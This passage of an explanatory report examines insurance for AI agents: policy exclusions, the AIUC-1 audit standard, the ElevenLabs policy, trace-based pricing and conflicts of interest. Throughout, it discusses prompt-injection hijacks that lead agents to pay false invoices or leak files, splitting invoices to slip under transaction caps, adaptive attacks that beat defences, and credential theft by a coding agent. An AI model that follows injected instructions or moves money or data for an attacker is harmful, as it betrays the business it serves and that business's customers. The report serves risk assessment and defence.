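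Lawyers for policyholders object mainly to how broad the wording is. In *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Dubose and Van Houten (2026) criticise exclusions for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. In *AI Exclusions*, Harrington (2026) compares Berkley's wording to an exclusion for any use of a computer, which would make a modern policy nearly worthless. The comparison is partly fair, because ordinary office software now includes AI and a business could not easily show that a loss had no connection to it. Rosanes adds that businesses could buy separate cyber insurance when liability insurers excluded cyber losses, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI coverage for contractors among policies filed with state regulators.

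Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly, which also gives policyholders legal arguments. It advises businesses to negotiate exceptions before renewal, including one for security failures. That exception may be the most valuable for a company that uses agents, because it could restore cover for a hijack while leaving the agent's own mistakes excluded. It would do so only if the policy defines a security failure to include instructions that reach an agent through a channel it has permission to read.

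## AIUC-1: insurance tied to an audit of the agent

An insurer that doesn't know what each customer's agent can do has to charge careful and careless customers the same premium. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to give insurers that information by auditing and attacking an agent before anyone insures it. The company launched in July 2025, and its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI testing organisation METR (Fortune, 2025). Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that it has since raised $40 million.

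Kvist and Dattani described their plan in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. Under the plan, a standard lists the precautions an agent's vendor should take, and an audit checks whether the vendor takes them. Insurance pays for some of the losses that still occur, and vendors that meet more of the standard should pay lower premiums. The founders modeled the plan on the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752, which wrote building rules and sent inspectors to check houses.

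AIUC describes its certification process in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the evidence and issues the certificate.

### What the standard asks for

The standard, AIUC-1, had 51 active requirements in its July 2026 release, on subjects from customer data to biological weapons. Each requirement has core controls, and most also have supplemental ones. These bear most directly on injection and permissions:

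| Requirement | Core controls | Supplemental controls |
|---|---|---|
| A003: data access | Limit data to what the task or user's role needs | Separate identity for each agent, temporary permissions |
| B001: adversarial testing | Attack the agent at least quarterly, including by injection | Combine with other security tests |
| B002: detecting attacks | Monitor for injection patterns, review the rules quarterly | Flag attacks before the model reads them |
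| B005: input filtering | Filter inputs automatically before they reach the model | Log blocked inputs and adjust the filter |
| B006: unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to approved services, alert staff to violations | Isolated environment, a policy check before each tool call |
| D003: tool calls | Approved tools only, rate limits, transaction caps, logs | Human approval for sensitive actions |
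| D004: testing of tool calls | Outside tests at least every three months | None |

The transaction caps in D003 could prevent a large theft without relying on the model's judgment. If the wholesaler's agent can pay at most $5,000 at a time, it can't pay a false invoice for $60,000. An attacker could still split the amount into smaller invoices, unless the rate limit blocks them.

Human approval, isolation, and a full, tamper-evident record of the agent's tool calls and approvals are only supplemental controls, so an agent could presumably earn a certificate without any of them. Basic logs of inputs and outputs are a core control, but the fuller record would help a policyholder prove that a stranger's text had caused a loss.

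AIUC-1 allows an agent to have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so it is more permissive than Leung and colleagues, who advise deployers to remove one part before looking for insurance. An insurer might cover such an agent if it has good controls, but the insurer would then be relying on those controls to stop attacks that the tests did not include.

### Rules for coding agents

The first 2026 revision of AIUC-1 was mostly cleanup, merging two documentation requirements into others. By July, the standard also had two requirements that matter mainly for coding agents.

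A008 concerns passwords, access tokens and other secrets. Vendors should detect secrets that users paste into prompts and keep secrets out of generated code. They should also store secrets securely, for example by fetching a token only when a tool needs it instead of leaving it where the model can read it. This would make some thefts harder, but it might not have stopped Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, which read credentials from another running process.

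B010 covers the quality of the code an agent writes. Vendors should steer agents towards parameterised database queries and check that any software package an agent recommends exists. These precautions protect the people who use the code but do little to stop a hijacked agent from stealing credentials.

B006 covers a danger closer to the one posed by the malicious OpenClaw skills. Its supplemental controls include scanning an agent's skills, rules and other configuration files for injected instructions, and watching for changes to a tool's description after someone has approved it.

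Vendors of coding agents have started to use the certificate. In August, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that Cursor, a widely used coding tool, had added AIUC-1 to the certifications listed on its security page. Cursor provides the certificates and reports on request, so a buyer has to ask which version of the agent the auditor examined.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents that handle work such as customer support and sales calls.

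| Term | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Losses covered | Financial loss from hallucinations (false statements by the AI), and data leakage |
| Who carries the risk | Established insurers, not named |
| Tests | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories |
| Test results | No success or failure rates |
| Limit, deductible and premium | No figures |
| Exclusions | No list |

The description of the covered losses comes from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. A policy that covers data leaks regardless of cause would cover the theft of a customer file by injection. The policy might not cover money that a hijacked agent sends to a criminal, because the payment is neither a false statement nor a data leak. Kvist lists unauthorised actions among the risks that the certification addresses, but the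 insurance does not necessarily cover every risk that the agent is tested for.

ElevenLabs says the tests drew on documented AI failures, including injections, and confirmed that its agents were robust. The 5,835 tests were spread over 14 categories, an average of 417 each, so the evidence for any one category is weaker than the total suggests. If 417 tests used injections and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, by the usual 95% standard. If the agent faced 60 attacks a year and each success cost $200,000, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from zero to about $86,000.

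The number of attacks on a voice agent may be especially hard to predict. An attacker has to hide instructions in a message to hijack the wholesaler's email agent, but anyone can ring a customer support line and try to talk the agent into something.

It is also unclear how much the policy helps businesses that use ElevenLabs' agents. The company presents the cover as a benefit to them, but it also invites them to certify their own agents, which suggests that they do not automatically share its certificate or cover. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, and one customer took four weeks to certify an agent that answers property enquiries. As with other vendors' policies, a damages cap in ElevenLabs' customer contracts could also limit what the insurers pay.

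### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla and Testudo also sell AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's market, but their policies cover different events. When it launched in 2025, Armilla's policy paid out only if the AI performed worse than it had in Armilla's initial assessment, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time instead of 95%. A single mistake was not enough for a claim.

That trigger is poorly suited to prompt injection because it is designed for an AI that gradually deteriorates. If the wholesaler's agent were hijacked once in 200,000 emails, it would still be as accurate as ever by any ordinary measure, so the wholesaler would need policy wording that counts a successful attack as a failure in itself.

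Testudo concentrates on lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI. Such insurance could help if the wholesaler's customers sued over the leaked file, but it would not normally replace money stolen from the wholesaler's own account. A buyer comparing the two therefore needs to check which losses trigger each policy before comparing their limits.

### Pricing from frequency and severity

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often claims will occur (frequency) and multiplies that by how much it expects to pay on each (severity). It then adds its expenses and a charge for unusually bad years. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's autonomy should be one of the main factors in the price because it affects both frequency and severity. The same model is a modest risk when it drafts text for a person to check, but a much larger one inside a payment system.

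Under the earlier invented assumptions, the wholesaler's agent with full permissions is hijacked an average of 0.6 times a year, and each hijack costs $200,000. Suppose a policy has a $25,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, and pays at most $100,000 per hijack. The insurer would expect to pay 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000 a year. If the agent cannot send anything out, each hijack costs $5,000, which is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing.

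Few small businesses would pay more than $60,000 a year for that cover. The insurer would probably refuse to insure the wholesaler or require it to restrict the agent, and that requirement may change behaviour more than a discount would.

Because it has no history of claims to work from, AIUC proposes to estimate the frequency of claims from adversarial tests. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the tests produce a large pool of synthetic data that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, also recommends using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data".

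Test scores are a reasonable way to rank agents, but they cannot tell an insurer how many attacks to expect.

### Trace-economic underwriting

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use records of what agents actually did. A trace is the sequence of messages and tool calls an agent makes during a task. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, prices each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. It works in four steps:

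1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero.
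3. It combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions to rate the whole trace.
4. It uses that rating, the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance contract to estimate the loss the insurer would pay.

The last step uses this formula:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

L is the expected payment, p is the probability of a claim, and v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. The customer keeps a share ρ of each loss. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E is the average over possible losses.

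Suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, v is 0.9 and the customer keeps 10%. A $10,000 deductible leaves $50,000 of the loss, which the policy limit caps at $40,000. The expected payment is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $40,000, or $324. The premium is that amount plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every user of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while the price from their method differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000.

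The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' own rules also determined the simulated losses. A small error shows that the method can recover those rules, but real losses might follow different ones. Experts reviewed 300 of the loss estimates and accepted 295 unchanged, which makes the rules plausible but does not show that an insurer would have paid those amounts.

The method performed less well on real traces. On 5,000 coding runs from the public dataset SWE-smith, the risk score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 67.6%, but its scores would be hard for an insurer to explain to a customer disputing a premium.

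The score can also trigger precautions before an action takes effect. The agent's software requests a review when the review would reduce expected claims by more than it costs. On 1,000 SWE-smith traces, this rule reduced the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Insurers may benefit more from preventing such losses than from predicting them accurately.

These results concern ordinary errors. The paper's motivating examples are agents that deleted databases and home directories by mistake, and the SWE-smith traces record agents attempting programming tasks with no attacker involved. Xu and colleagues also compared their loss categories with 10,037 recorded security incidents, but that comparison tests whether the categories are complete, not whether the score can detect a hijack.

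It might not, because the trace looks the same whether the wholesaler's agent emails a price list to a thief or to a genuine customer. Both traces show the agent reading a file and sending a message. None of the five scores records who wrote the text that led to the action. An insurer could add that information, perhaps from labels like those CaMeL attaches to data, and then charge more for traces in which a stranger's text influenced a payment or an outgoing file.

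The method also needs agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and enough comparable past tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that an insurer needs more data the more features it has to consider, and conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. An insurer that accepted this conclusion would cover an agent that answers delivery enquiries, but not an employee's copy of OpenClaw.

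### Does insurance make agents safer?

Insurers have improved safety before, and Trout and colleagues give two examples. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, and a project used malpractice claims to improve medical practice and helped sharply reduce deaths. In both cases, researchers could learn from accidents and recommend precautions that stayed useful for years.

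Stopping the agent from sending anything out would cost the wholesaler $12,000 a year in lost savings but reduce expected losses by $117,000. If an insurer covered those losses in full and lowered the premium by the same amount, the wholesaler would gain $105,000 a year by restricting the agent.

But the incentive also depends on liability. In the earlier comparison of permissions, a wholesaler that bears only a tenth of any loss does slightly better with full permissions, and a perfectly priced insurance policy would not change that.

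Insurance can also make a business less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Zhu draws on cyber insurance research that models the customer, the attacker and the insurer together, since the customer's precautions may change once the insurer covers losses. Insurers usually address this with a deductible. If the wholesaler's premium did not depend on the agent's permissions, restricting the agent would save the wholesaler money only if the deductible exceeded $25,000 per hijack.

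A vendor that fails a core requirement should not get the certificate, so an audit does not rely on the customer's response to prices. Even a vendor that never makes a claim may fix weaknesses to pass. ElevenLabs says the property company's agent became more secure during certification, but it has published no measurements from before and after.

Neely goes further, arguing that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." That is not yet true, because companies already use agents under insurance policies that do not mention AI. It could become true for vendors whose largest customers insist on certification, but not for a small business that installs a free agent.

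Xu and colleagues state that closed claim histories for AI agents do not exist, so insurers cannot yet check whether certified firms have smaller losses than uncertified ones. Dattani also pointed out that companies often absorb small AI losses themselves, and insurers may never hear about them. Even a later comparison could mislead, because vendors that volunteer for an audit are probably more cautious to begin with.

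### Attackers and updates after the audit

Unlike faulty wiring, attackers adapt to inspections. AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests at least every quarter, so an attack invented the day after a test could work for almost three months before the next one. If the testers use a fixed collection of attacks, they may miss it then too. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past all eight tested defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%.

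tairc also objects to reducing a test to one success rate. An agent may repeat an attacker's text, propose a forbidden action, or attempt the action and have other software block it. Those outcomes should affect a premium very differently. If most injections fool the wholesaler's model but a transaction cap stops every resulting payment, its insurer has less to fear than a high success rate suggests.

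Updates can make a certificate out of date even when no new attack has appeared. Claude Opus 5.5 came out less than three months after Opus 5 and was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. AIUC-1 directs vendors to decide which changes need formal approval, including a change of model, and to run their own tests before making them. The outside tests can still come weeks after the change.

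The standard also gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. That threshold could miss a large increase in an insurer's expected claims. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 2%, expected claims double, but the share of attacks the agent resists falls only from 99% to 98%.

AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after any important change to its model, tools or permissions, or to the threats it faces. It also says in its filing that a certificate cannot show that a particular company has configured an agent safely. A certified email agent at the wholesaler could therefore still become dangerous once someone connects it to the bank account.

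### Conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers this combination of roles the most consequential question about the scheme. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

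The vendor can also influence the audit. It chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, which may encourage quick and easy audits. It also decides which agent to submit and which tools and data the audit covers, so it could submit a version with few permissions for certification and sell customers one with many more. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check the exact agent, model version, tools and data flows, and to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the annual audit.

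AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to repay investors when a highly rated bond failed. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on its share of the losses. Other insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and AIUC has not disclosed its own share. A company that earns fees and commissions on every policy but pays little of each claim could still profit from certifying too many agents, at least until the insurers noticed and withdrew.

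Those insurers are another check because they can reject AIUC's evidence or demand their own tests. AIUC also acknowledges its commercial interest in outside audits and warns that relying on a few testing companies could create "correlated false confidence". Publishing the test results, including the attacks that succeeded, would help outsiders judge whether the founders' incentive is working.

### The $100 billion scenario

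Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. AIUC led their report, and several co-authors work for the insurer QBE or the broker Aon. All three companies could gain from greater demand for AI insurance. According to the report, listed authors other than Trout do not necessarily agree with every claim.

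The scenario assumes that the $100 billion event happens, that it sets off an economic slowdown, and that insurers make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. The precedent for the withdrawal is the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism insurance collapsed and, according to the report, construction froze and airlines stopped flying. If the total loss were $3 trillion, indirect effects would account for 97% of it, so the result depends far more on how businesses and insurers react than on the original damage. The report presents this as a worst case, and its summary gives no probability for it.

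According to the report, three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, and this concentration makes a large loss plausible. Trout and colleagues still believe that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and develop common standards. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models. If an insurer applied this exclusion to a shared injection flaw, even a business with a certified agent could have no cover.
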